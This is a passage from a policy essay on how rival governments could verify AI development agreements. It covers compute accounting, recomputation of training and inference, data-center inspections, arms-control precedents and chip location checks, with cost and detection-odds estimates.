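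Compute accounting is the main tool within a declared site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data center would keep a registry of its chips' activities, let the other side check it, and then show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this last argument non-trivial, as the example cluster illustrates.

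Over 90 days, the 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. If the verifier (whoever checks the declaration) accepts that the chips ran at 35 percent utilization, the declared run accounts for all of those hours. But a cheating developer could blame inefficiency for hours it spent on a secret run, so Baker and colleagues recommend that verifiers assume a high utilization. At 50 percent, the declared run accounts for only 151 million chip-hours, and the other 65 million would be enough for a secret run of about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. An honest developer with slow software could therefore look guilty and would struggle to prove that it made no secret run.

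Baker and colleagues report that real utilization can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. A developer could also cheat by padding its declared code with calculations its chips never performed. Power readings offer a separate check. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter can often detect training hidden among declared inference.

### How a verifier would check a declared run

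A verifier can check a training run by rerunning short pieces of it from known starting points. Training the whole model again would need as much compute as the original run, and comparing the results would not work, because two honest runs of the same procedure from different random starting points end with different parameters.

1. **Commit.** Before training, the developer fixes its code, data and random starting values and hands over their hashes. During the run it regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters and of the other information needed to resume training, and hashes those too. It can combine thousands of hashes into a single one, using a structure called a Merkle tree, and still prove later that a particular checkpoint was among them.
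2. **Sample.** Once the developer has handed over the hashes, the verifier chooses segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between one checkpoint and the next.
3. **Recompute.** For each chosen segment, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, confirms that it matches the hash, and repeats the same training steps on the same data.
4. **Compare.** The verifier measures how far its own result is from the checkpoint that the developer declared for the end of the segment.

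Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, express the comparison as a ratio. Let w be the parameters at the start of a segment, w′ the declared parameters at the end, and ŵ the parameters that the verifier obtains:

error = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

The numerator is the distance between the two end points, and the denominator is how far training moved the model. An exact match gives an error of 0. If the developer skipped the segment and submitted the same checkpoint for its start and end, the error is 1. The verifier accepts a segment when the error is below a tolerance set in advance.

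The order of the first two steps matters because a developer that knew which segments the verifier would choose could compute only those and invent the rest. Revealing the choices gradually during training is also risky. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the verifier draws a fixed number of segments, the developer knows after the last draw that it can safely fake the rest of the run. They suggest giving each segment the same independent chance of selection, so that the developer can't predict later draws from past ones.

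Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced logging checkpoints during training and rerunning some of the segments between them in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They found that repeating a single step gives almost no error but that variation grows with the number of steps, which is a reason to keep segments short. Later researchers found ways to forge logs that passed the check with less computation than honest training.

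Yonadav Shavit adapted the method to agreements between states in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). He proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory, so that inspectors could later ask the developer to show which training run produced it. He also wanted governments to monitor the chip supply, because inspectors could not check a hidden stock of chips.

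The same year, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, addressed forged logs. Baker and colleagues explain that a declared run must be reproducible, and it must be infeasible to produce the same records without carrying out the run. In one attack, the developer joins records from different runs. The false join affects only one point in the log, so random sampling would probably miss it.

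Choi and colleagues proposed tests that a verifier can run on every segment of the training run with little compute, such as checking whether the parameters change abruptly. A verifier can also check whether each checkpoint has memorized the data the model saw most recently. Requiring the starting values and data order to be verifiably random defeats attacks that depend on choosing either one carefully.

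These defenses have had only limited testing, and new attacks remain possible. A developer might submit code that looks like training but loads parameters it calculated beforehand. Reinforcement learning is also a problem because the model learns from feedback on its own attempts. It generates much of its data during training, so that data can't be shuffled in advance. Baker and colleagues think verifiers might handle this by examining how the developer generates the data.

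### Why an honest rerun can give a different result

Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after most calculations. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000. Adding 0.4 again still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. An AI chip divides long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips divide them differently, so their totals can differ slightly. These differences carry into every later step of training.

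A verifier could tolerate small differences, but a developer could then cheat within the tolerance. In the SciCheck experiments, one of the three types of network used operations whose results did not repeat exactly, so its tolerance had to be as high as 0.84. In one case, a developer performed 35 of a segment's 50 training steps and faked the rest. The error was 0.58, below that verifier's tolerance of 0.65, so the segment passed.

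Making the results match exactly removes this hiding place. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat any training step on NVIDIA chips, Apple chips or ordinary processors and get the same result down to the last bit. Their software always adds numbers in the same order and draws random numbers according to their position in the run, regardless of how the hardware splits the work. Where chips differ, it copies the behavior of the least capable, which makes it somewhat slower. Donaghy and colleagues work at Gensyn, a company that develops verification tools for machine learning and so benefits if others adopt the approach.

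Gensyn also describes a system for settling disputes, called Verde, which finds the first training step, and then the first operation within it, on which developer and verifier disagree. Referees repeat only that operation. This could be useful between two hostile governments, because a third country could check a vague accusation of cheating by repeating one calculation.

Repeating a training run exactly may be getting faster. *CertiSum* (2026) reports bit-identical training on NVIDIA and AMD chips, even when the developer divides the work among them differently, and often at higher speed than training in BF16, a common number format. The method uses very low-precision numbers, so it would mainly help developers who are willing to train that way. The paper lists audits of training on different hardware as one use, and a rival might insist on these to avoid relying on the developer's type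 of chip.

### Sampling odds and the cost of checking

Suppose a developer divides its run into n = 1,000 segments and fakes 100 of them. The verifier picks k = 29 at random. The first has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being genuine. If it is, the second has an 899 in 999 chance, and so on. Multiplying these 29 chances gives about a 4.5 percent chance that all the picked segments are genuine, so the verifier has about a 95.5 percent chance of picking at least one fake.

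Nguyen and colleagues use a simpler formula that slightly understates the odds. The chance of catching the developer is at least 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s is the fake share of the run. The figures below use this formula and assume that every fake segment fails the comparison.

| Segments checked | 10% of run fake | 1% fake | 0.1% fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 29 | 95% | 25% | 3% |
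| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

Sampling is therefore good at catching a developer that uses a substantial part of its declared compute for something else. Ten percent of the example run would be 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU threshold, and 29 checks would probably reveal it. It is poor at finding a single altered segment, though. Donaghy and colleagues stress that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers, which is one reason they want many independent auditors to together cover every step.

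The odds of catching a fake segment depend on the share of the run that is fake and hardly at all on the number of segments, but the compute needed for the check depends heavily on the length of each segment. With 1,000 segments, rerunning 29 takes 2.9 percent of the original compute. If the two governments had a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips, a hundredth the size of the developer's, the check would take 261 days. With 100,000 segments, rerunning 29 would take less than three days.

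The developer would then have to save a checkpoint about every 78 seconds. For a model with a trillion parameters, each checkpoint might take up 12 terabytes, and the full set would take up 1.2 million terabytes. Deleting checkpoints the verifier has decided not to check would save space. In SciCheck, committing and clearing the checkpoints after each pass through the data cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

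### What the experiments of 2026 found

The SciCheck experiments tested the whole procedure against deliberate cheating. Nguyen and colleagues trained three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, in 2,700 runs. Some runs were honest. In others, a simulated cheater reversed the direction of some updates, corrupted part of the training data, or stopped early and filled in the remaining records with slightly noisy copies of genuine ones. The verifier checked ten segments of each run. It also trained the same network itself and compared statistics from the two runs.

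In the main experiment, the verifier rejected every run with reversed updates or corrupted data. It also caught every run that was half faked, but missed 2 to 4 percent of those that were 30 percent faked. It missed 31 to 47 percent of runs that were 10 percent faked, depending on the network, which roughly matches the 35 percent that the formula gives for ten checks. Only recomputation exposed the faked runs, because the cheat had copied their statistics from real training and so checking the statistics didn't help.

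The verifier wrongly rejected 4.4 percent of the honest runs for one of the three networks and none for the other two. That might be acceptable in ordinary research, but a country that declared 50 honest runs a year and faced the 4.4 percent error rate would expect about two false accusations a year, each of which might lead to sabotage. A single failed check should therefore lead to more checks. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence first ask for clarification, and only then move to focused investigations or demands for a temporary pause.

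Verification in SciCheck took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the network. Most of that was the verifier's own reference run, and the spot-check alone took under 1.5 seconds. No government could afford a reference run for a frontier model, but the spot-check accounted for most of the accuracy. The larger uncertainty is whether the results hold at scale, since a model with a trillion parameters is two million times as large as the largest network in the experiments. Nguyen and colleagues also did not test forgers who design their logs to pass recomputation.

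Open-1B shows that exact replay can work for a much larger model, though one still far below the frontier. Its developers also published everything, including the data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, which a company with trade secrets would not do. For proprietary models, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes recomputing recorded blocks of work inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents secret from the machine's operator. The verifier can check each block separately, so adding more environments speeds up the audit.

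### Rerunning inference

A check limited to training would miss much of an intelligence recursion, because AI systems that do research run on inference. A verifier can rerun a random sample of the prompts that a model received and see whether the answers match the declared ones. The prompts would also help show whether the model was answering customers or designing its successor. They may contain private conversations and company secrets, so the check would have to run on the protected computers.

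Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that inference is more repeatable than engineers often assume. Running the same models on the same inputs with widely used, unmodified software gave results identical to the last bit, as long as the chip type, software, number format, division of work among chips, and number of requests processed together stayed the same. True randomness appeared only with certain older routines for compressed models.

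The last of these conditions changes from moment to moment, so the operator would have to record one extra whole number each time the model runs. An earlier fix, which made results independent of the number of requests, reduced the system's output by about 20 percent. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact results of several NVIDIA chips, so a verifier might not need the operator's hardware. He tested it on a complete pass through one small model, and it would have to be updated for new chips and software.

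Exact results also matter because an operator could use small unexplained differences in a model's answers to send hidden messages. Servers that claimed to be doing inference could then exchange the data they need to train a model together. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum essay, sets out three conditions, at least one of which would have to hold before its author would trust inference checks to slow training substantially:

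- recomputation reduces the capacity for hidden messages to below 0.01 percent;
- the operator proves that declared work accounts for over 95 percent of computation;
- the operator wipes the servers' memory every few minutes.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of them.

### Amodo's pilot

A pilot by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, may be the nearest thing to a working system for a real data center. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written after late July 2026, says the firm is creating a recomputation system on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The system combines network taps, which copy or record the data passing through a cable, with DiFR, which compares a model's answers with a rerun while allowing for small numerical differences.

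Amodo gives no error rates or costs for the pilot and does not say that outsiders have tried to attack it. The firm sells engineering in this field and would gain if governments funded such work. The pilot also covered only a single rack, while Baker and colleagues want to cover thousands of chips. But unlike the SciCheck experiments, it addresses how a verifier can know that the records it receives describe what the machines did. Taps help because the operator does not write the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes that taps hash everything entering or leaving a data center, so that an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash.

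The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, sketches a similar design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. The verifier samples records that the operator committed to earlier and reruns them on several different trusted computers, so that one compromised machine cannot decide the result. Scher and Thiergart, also at MIRI, had warned in 2024 that computers both governments trust would be "a tall order."

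Independent attempts to break such systems would be better evidence than a demonstration by their builder. Lucid Computing, a startup with its own commercial interest in verification, is running a testbed in Europe on NVIDIA H100 servers. According to Amodo, a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says the aim is to find out which combinations of recomputation, power readings, network records and reports from the chips withstand attack, and at what cost.

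## Inspecting data centers

Recomputation can show that a developer's chips did the work it declared, but it can't confirm how many chips a site holds. Compute accounting, which is used to check whether enough chip-hours remain for a secret run, also depends on that number. Inspectors can confirm it by visiting the site and counting the chips. They can also see how the chips are connected and leave cameras so that nobody moves chips unnoticed between visits.

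MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), includes a detailed plan for such inspections. The treaty is meant to halt AI development before it produces systems far smarter than people, because Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could control them. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about 1/270 of the example run of 2.7 × 10^26. Rivals who only wanted to deter each other would probably set a much higher limit, but their inspectors would have to do most of the same work. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign such a treaty and that its numbers are best guesses.

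### The site list and the building

Inspections start from a register of chip clusters. Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to gather its clusters with more capacity than 16 H100s (a widely used NVIDIA chip) into declared facilities and submit a register of them. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. The register would give each cluster's location, the number and type of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach the 10^24 limit.

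Owners could keep their chips, although those with small clusters might have to move the chips into a bigger data center and use them remotely. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. Inspectors should be able to get from an international airport to any site within about 12 hours.

If every large cluster must be on the register, inspectors who find an unlisted one have proved a violation without having to work out what its chips were computing. But the register cannot reveal a site that the government left off it.

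Inspections of new sites would ideally start before the chips arrive. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes guidelines on designing nuclear facilities to be easier to inspect, and data centers could follow similar ones. While the walls are still open, inspectors can check the building for power lines, cable ducts or rooms missing from its plans. These are much harder to find once racks and cooling pipes fill the halls. Like cluster size, a design review gives early warning but does not show how the owner will use the building.

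Scher and colleagues also propose that countries keep AI chips out of facilities that house unrelated computers, so that inspectors have less to sort through. They compare this to a rule in START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch sites. They admit that many data centers already mix the two kinds of hardware and that separating them may cost more than it is worth.

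### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors check a random sample of chips against the register. The required sample size depends on how many chips the host might have taken. The next table uses the earlier example site, which has 100,000 chips, each almost exactly as fast as an H100.

| Chips missing | What they could compute elsewhere in 90 days | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
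|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | about 300 |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP | about 3,000 |
| 17 | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | about 16,000 |

For a threshold near the frontier, 300 checks would be enough, since 1,000 missing chips could perform only 1 percent of the example run. Taking a few chips from many sites would not help the host much either. If it removed 100 chips from each of ten such sites, 300 checks per site would have a 26 percent chance of detecting the removal at any given site, but about a 95 percent chance of detecting it at one or more of the ten. Under the MIRI draft, however, governments must monitor clusters of as few as 17 H100s, and a sample large enough to detect that many missing chips would include a sixth of the chips in the building.

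Checking a sample of chips from the register can reveal only missing chips. To find unregistered ones, inspectors have to pick racks at random on the floor and check that everything in them appears on the register. A host could also get around serial number checks by putting a genuine label on a broken or slower chip and sending the good one elsewhere. Running a short test program on some of the sampled chips would make this harder. Some AI chips also carry a secret digital key that identifies them, but Scher and Thiergart were unsure how well existing chips protect it from a determined state.

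### Seals, cameras and resident inspectors

A count is accurate only on the day of the visit, so inspectors need a way to detect later changes. The IAEA does this for nuclear material with more than 23,000 seals, over 1,400 surveillance cameras, and about 400 radiation and other sensors around the world. A seal on a server would be a tag or casing that visibly breaks when someone opens the server, but it would not prevent the opening or explain the reason for it. Technicians regularly open servers to replace failed parts, so without an agreed procedure for repairs, such as a log entry and a camera recording, ordinary maintenance would cause frequent false alarms.

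Cameras can confirm that nobody adds, removes or alters chips, or changes the cables between them, but they cannot show what the chips are computing. The host and the inspectors will probably disagree over who supplies the cameras, since a foreign camera could contain a listening device and the host's camera could play back old footage. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would install their own. One compromise would be for the inspectors to bring several identical cameras and let the host choose some to take apart before the rest are installed.

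Inspectors can also live near a site and monitor it continuously. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not enter the factory. This method suits missiles better than chips because a missile needs a large truck, while a technician could carry a server out to a car. People elsewhere can also use the chips remotely, and a finished model can be sent out over the network. Inspectors outside a data center would therefore have to monitor its power use, heat and network traffic as well as its gate.

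The MIRI draft goes much further than the inspections at Votkinsk, effectively giving inspectors the power to license AI development. Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to show the training code and data to the staff of a new international technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to confirm that the run used only techniques from an approved list and approve it in writing, and either side could refuse. If the verification methods available at the time could not rule out banned work, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

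Keeping inspectors at data centers permanently takes a lot of people. If two governments each kept two inspectors on duty at a site day and night, and each inspector worked 40 hours a week, the governments would together need about 17 inspectors for that site, or 1,700 for a hundred sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors for the whole world.

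### What inspectors can learn from people

None of these steps directly shows an intelligence recursion. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research.

Inspectors may learn more about this from the staff. The draft provides for interviews with researchers and for auditors stationed inside high-risk organizations. It also requires governments to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff in total, few enough for governments to keep track of a significant fraction. The interviews are meant to help enforce a ban on certain research, but inspectors under a deterrence agreement could also use them to ask who chooses the next experiment and who can stop it. If an advanced laboratory has hardly any researchers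 left to interview, that could be a sign that AI is doing much of its research.

Interviews depend on people feeling safe enough to tell the truth. The draft would let the researcher's home government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but an employee who knows about a secret state project is unlikely to describe it with an official in the room.

### Visits to sites that are not on the list

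The IAEA compares governments' declarations with its own inspectors' findings and with other information, including tips from other governments. It has used member states' intelligence on undeclared enrichment in Iran, and it demanded a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium production.

The MIRI draft calls such visits challenge inspections and bases them on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member request one anywhere on another member's territory. The draft's version would work as follows:

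1. A country with credible information about dangerous AI activities asks for an inspection.
2. An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, must approve it by consensus.
3. The inspected country must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch it and search people and vehicles that leave.
4. Inspectors whom both countries have accepted carry out the visit and report only what bears on the agreement.

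No country would have to accept more than 20 visits a year. But the second step undermines the rest because it requires consensus on the council. The United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own soil, so neither could force the other to accept one.

Experience with chemical weapons points to a different weakness in formal challenge inspections. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that these inspections tend not to happen when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron, because no state is willing to make the accusation. They suggest that unusual readings from compute monitoring should trigger an inspection automatically. Automatic triggers would matter less between the United States and China, which accuse each other readily. Inspectors would also have to visit a data center after every unusual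 reading, including those caused by a new cooling system or a software fault.

With 24 hours' notice of a challenge inspection, a host would have little time to empty a large site unobserved, but it could erase software in minutes. Inspectors would therefore probably find the chips but learn little about how they had been used. If the agreement bans unlisted clusters, finding one is enough to show a violation. Without such a ban, the host can say that the site served customers.

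Inspectors also need to know where the data centers are. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At 35 percent utilization, performing 10^26 FLOP in a year would take about 9,000 H100s, so a secret site that could cross that threshold might be just large enough to find. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in a year would take only about 90. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If so, after two years 1,000 H100s could do what had taken 9,000. They are unsure whether intelligence services could find a site that size.

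Scher and Thiergart were more pessimistic in 2024. They thought searching for secret data centers might work if governments needed to find only those with more than 50,000 chips, and they preferred to track chips from the factory. Fewer than 20 plants in the world make the most advanced chips. But millions of AI chips were already in use by then, with no central record of where they were.

### Access in place of technology

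The 2024 report's main argument for inspections is that governments need not wait for better hardware, because inspectors with access to a site can often find out what a future chip would report. For example, a chip could prove its rough location by answering signals from servers in known places, since replies from farther away take longer. Scher and Thiergart expected versions that could resist tampering by a state to be at least two years away. Registers and counts of chips can also show where chips are, and they judged both feasible in less than a year. Joint monitoring of everything that passes through a site's gates would take less than two years.

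Later evidence has so far strengthened this argument. In 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on chips with such features and still thought good ones would take two to five years.

It is harder to see what the chips are doing, but Scher and Thiergart argue that access helps there too. One method is to divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow links can carry a chatbot's text but not the data that thousands of chips must exchange to train one model efficiently. Engineers could do this largely with existing equipment, and inspectors could check the cables in person and by camera without seeing any code. However, the limits may also block legitimate uses such as generating video, and new training methods might get around them.

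Another method starts with a single intrusive visit. An inspector reads the code while the chips run an approved workload and records the power they draw. Afterwards the inspector monitors only the power draw and looks for departures from that record. Without the first visit, a developer could probably make training look like inference in the power readings, for example by training 20 percent more slowly.

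The case for inspection is strongest for physical facts such as the number of chips and the layout of cables. It is weaker for software, because recomputation needs computers that both sides trust, and giving inspectors access does not provide them. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the approaches they review need years of research first. Access also replaces a technical problem with a political one. Scher and Thiergart assume worldwide political will similar to the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Two rivals threatening to sabotage each other are far from that, although fear of sabotage might bring them somewhat closer.

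### Lessons from arms control

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University analyzed a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties dating from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties used their own inspectors in 95 percent of cases. An international body supplied the inspectors in 4.9 percent of cases in two-state treaties and 47.4 percent in treaties with more members, which fits 3 of 61 mechanisms and 18 of 38. International bodies also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often.

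The team did this work at a two-day research event. The 99 mechanisms are not independent, since a single treaty can supply several, and the data describe how negotiators designed inspections, not whether those inspections detected violations. Within those limits, the pattern makes sense because two states can manage visits to each other, but a hundred states would need thousands of separate arrangements.

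| Regime | Who inspects | Scale | What inspectors look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (1987) | The two parties | About 30 residents at Votkinsk for 13 years | Vehicles leaving a missile factory |
| START I (1991) | The two parties | Hundreds of visits in the first few years | Declared nuclear forces |
| IAEA safeguards | International staff | About 3,000 verification activities a year | Nuclear material and facilities |
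| Chemical Weapons Convention | International staff | About 100 inspectors; 97 declared production facilities | Chemical plants and the destruction of weapons |

The Uppsala team counts more than 1,300 facilities under the IAEA, while the MIRI draft counts over 700 nuclear facilities, probably because the two define a facility differently. By the Uppsala count, the agency carries out two or three activities per facility each year, far short of a permanent presence. It can work this way partly because its cameras and seals continue to monitor facilities after inspectors leave.

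Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international organization for AI that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power use, chip exports and cloud services, supported by visits. Under the MIRI draft, an international body would keep the registers, and the United States and China would each run their own verification as well. The two countries' own verification is probably more important for deterrence between them, because each government would have to decide for itself whether to attack and would trust its own people's evidence most. The international body's findings would be more useful for persuading everyone else.

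All ten clauses in the database that forbid interfering with the other side's satellites and sensors come from two-state treaties, as do all seven that forbid concealment. A similar promise not to hide data centers from satellites would require no visits.

Three differences limit the comparison between AI inspections and nuclear or chemical ones. Nuclear and chemical inspectors mostly look for particular substances, such as the nerve gas sarin, which has no civilian use, but the same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so inspectors who can read training code may soon leave to work for the companies they inspected. Reading serial numbers takes less specialized skill, which is another reason to rely on hardware checks where possible.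 Finally, the rules for chemical inspections have changed little since 1997, but AI inspectors would have to revise theirs every year or two.

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the dialogue Washington and Beijing agreed on in September has no verification or enforcement mechanism. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that experts from the two countries published ideas for the official talks that month, covering red lines around nuclear systems, human control of major cyberattacks and a military hotline. None of these ideas would require anyone to enter a data center.

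### The price of openness

An inspector who checks compliance inevitably learns other things about the company. A chip count reveals how much compute it has, and the cables show how its engineers connected the chips. The training code contains its methods, and a checkpoint is a copy of its product. Scher and Thiergart write that in some futures a government might guard its AI code and model parameters as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

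The MIRI draft would bar inspectors from taking data or storage devices off site, and officials could see training data only under supervision, with each access recorded. But developers would have to give the international body copies of their models on request, and that body would have to pass all information relevant to compliance to the United States and China. Read literally, this could give one side's model to the other. The draft lists leaks and the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of its plan. These drawbacks are acceptable under the plan because it also stops everyone from building anything much better. Under deterrence, competition would continue, and a leaked model would help the rival catch up.

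Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control depends on monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. When no level of monitoring meets both conditions, states keep arming. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this argument to AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection. They say AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look the same and run through the whole economy.

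This is why they reject an "IAEA for AI." States could admit nuclear inspectors because a power plant reveals little about a country's military. To verify limits on a general-purpose AI model, they argue, inspectors would probably need its algorithms, training data and details of its use, which would expose military and commercial secrets far beyond the site. They instead want leading states and companies to form a cartel that keeps military AI recognizable, for example by running it on distinct hardware.

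Their objection is most convincing against agreements that treat military and civilian AI differently. A limit on cluster or training-run size applies to both, and inspectors can check much of it by counting chips. But *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for inspections that separate dangerous projects from consumer services, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips are for. A cartel would not solve that problem either, because a civilian company could start a recursion on ordinary hardware.

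Openness can also help an attacker. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that transparency may make a rival less suspicious but better able to attack. This is partly the purpose of MIRI's draft, which would gather chips into declared facilities so that governments could more easily watch them and disable them if necessary. Another article of the draft permits cyberattacks and military strikes on violators as a last resort. MAIM likewise depends on data centers staying vulnerable. So exposing targets is a drawback only if the exposure is unequal, or if a government attacks after a false alarm. But inspections would affect the two sides unequally, because the side that already had better spies would gain less new information.

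Iraq shows what happens when the inspected state has reason to think inspectors are spies. The UN Special Commission searched the country for banned weapons for most of the 1990s. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, partly to excuse its own obstruction, and the reports supported that accusation. The commission's inspectors had left in December 1998, and UN weapons inspectors did not return until late 2002.

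Inspecting a data center would create a risk of spying, because some inspection tools are designed to intercept data. A network tap that records traffic for recomputation could also collect customers' messages or help someone steal a model. Both governments would need to examine the equipment and agree on what it may transmit.

Careful procedures can limit the secrets that inspections expose. Under START, the host could cover the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. A data center operator could similarly cover its network switches and leave the chips' serial numbers visible. AI inspectors that report only a verdict might reduce leaks from software checks. The MIRI draft would let the most sensitive sites, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies, admit fewer foreign inspectors and rely more on automated monitoring, although these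 are also the sites that a rival would most want to see.

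## Reporting from AI chips and the equipment around them

Inspectors can count the chips at a site and leave cameras behind, but neither shows what the chips compute between visits. Researchers have proposed devices that would report on this continuously. Some would be part of the chip, and others would be attached to the network cables or the power supply. A rival government would rely on the reports only if it knew who built the devices and was confident that the operator could not interfere with them.

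| Family | What it senses | How the report reaches the verifier | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | The time a chip takes to answer a signal | The chip signs its answer and sends it to a server in a known place | The chip is within a certain distance of the server |
| Reports and limits built into the chip or its enclosure | Operations and memory use, and in some designs the code and data | A protected processor signs a summary | How much the chip computed, or that it kept to a rule |
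| Monitors outside the chip | Network data, electric current, power, heat | The verifier's own device records the reading and sends out a hash or a summary | The activity matches what the operator declared, or it doesn't |

The signatures in the table are digital. A device holds a secret number, its private key, and uses it to calculate a signature for each message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from that device and that nobody has changed it since. But a signature does not show that the reading was correct, because a genuine chip will also sign false readings that an operator feeds it.

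### Locating a chip by signal delay

A location check needs servers in known places, which engineers call landmarks. It works as follows:

1. A landmark sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it. Because the number is new each time, the operator can't reuse an old answer.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took.
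4. Other landmarks do the same, and the verifier works out which places are consistent with all the delays.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip can be no farther from the landmark than

d = 300 × t ÷ 2 kilometers

because the signal had to go both ways. A reply after 4 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 600 kilometers. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 1,900 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there could not answer a server in Kuala Lumpur in less than about 12.7 milliseconds. In practice it would need longer, since signals in optical fiber are about a third slower and cables rarely run straight.

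A fast reply proves that the chip is close, but a slow one could come from a distant chip or a nearby one with a poor connection. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test on a chip in a cloud data center. The measured delays ruled out 9 of 11 false locations around the world and were consistent with the true one. Such a check could show that a chip is in the wrong region, but it probably couldn't detect a move to the building next door.

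Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that delay checks could be in use within about a year. They put the cost at under $1 million to develop the software inside the chips and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. A basic version already works on H100 chips. The main gap in coverage is during transport and storage, because a chip cannot respond until it is installed and connected. An operator may also be able to distort the timing, and an attacker could take over a landmark, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend many landmarks and a central register of chips.

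A signed reply would also help inspectors detect fake equipment. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that the alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. A replica has no private key, so it could not have sent a signed reply to a landmark.

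Another of their proposals would require a chip's owner to send randomly chosen chips to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, which would be difficult if the chips were in another country. This needs no new technology, and it would add little work because data centers already remove failed chips regularly.

Between rival powers, location checks would mainly keep a chip register accurate between visits. They could reveal that chips had left a declared site.

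### Usage reports and limits inside the chip

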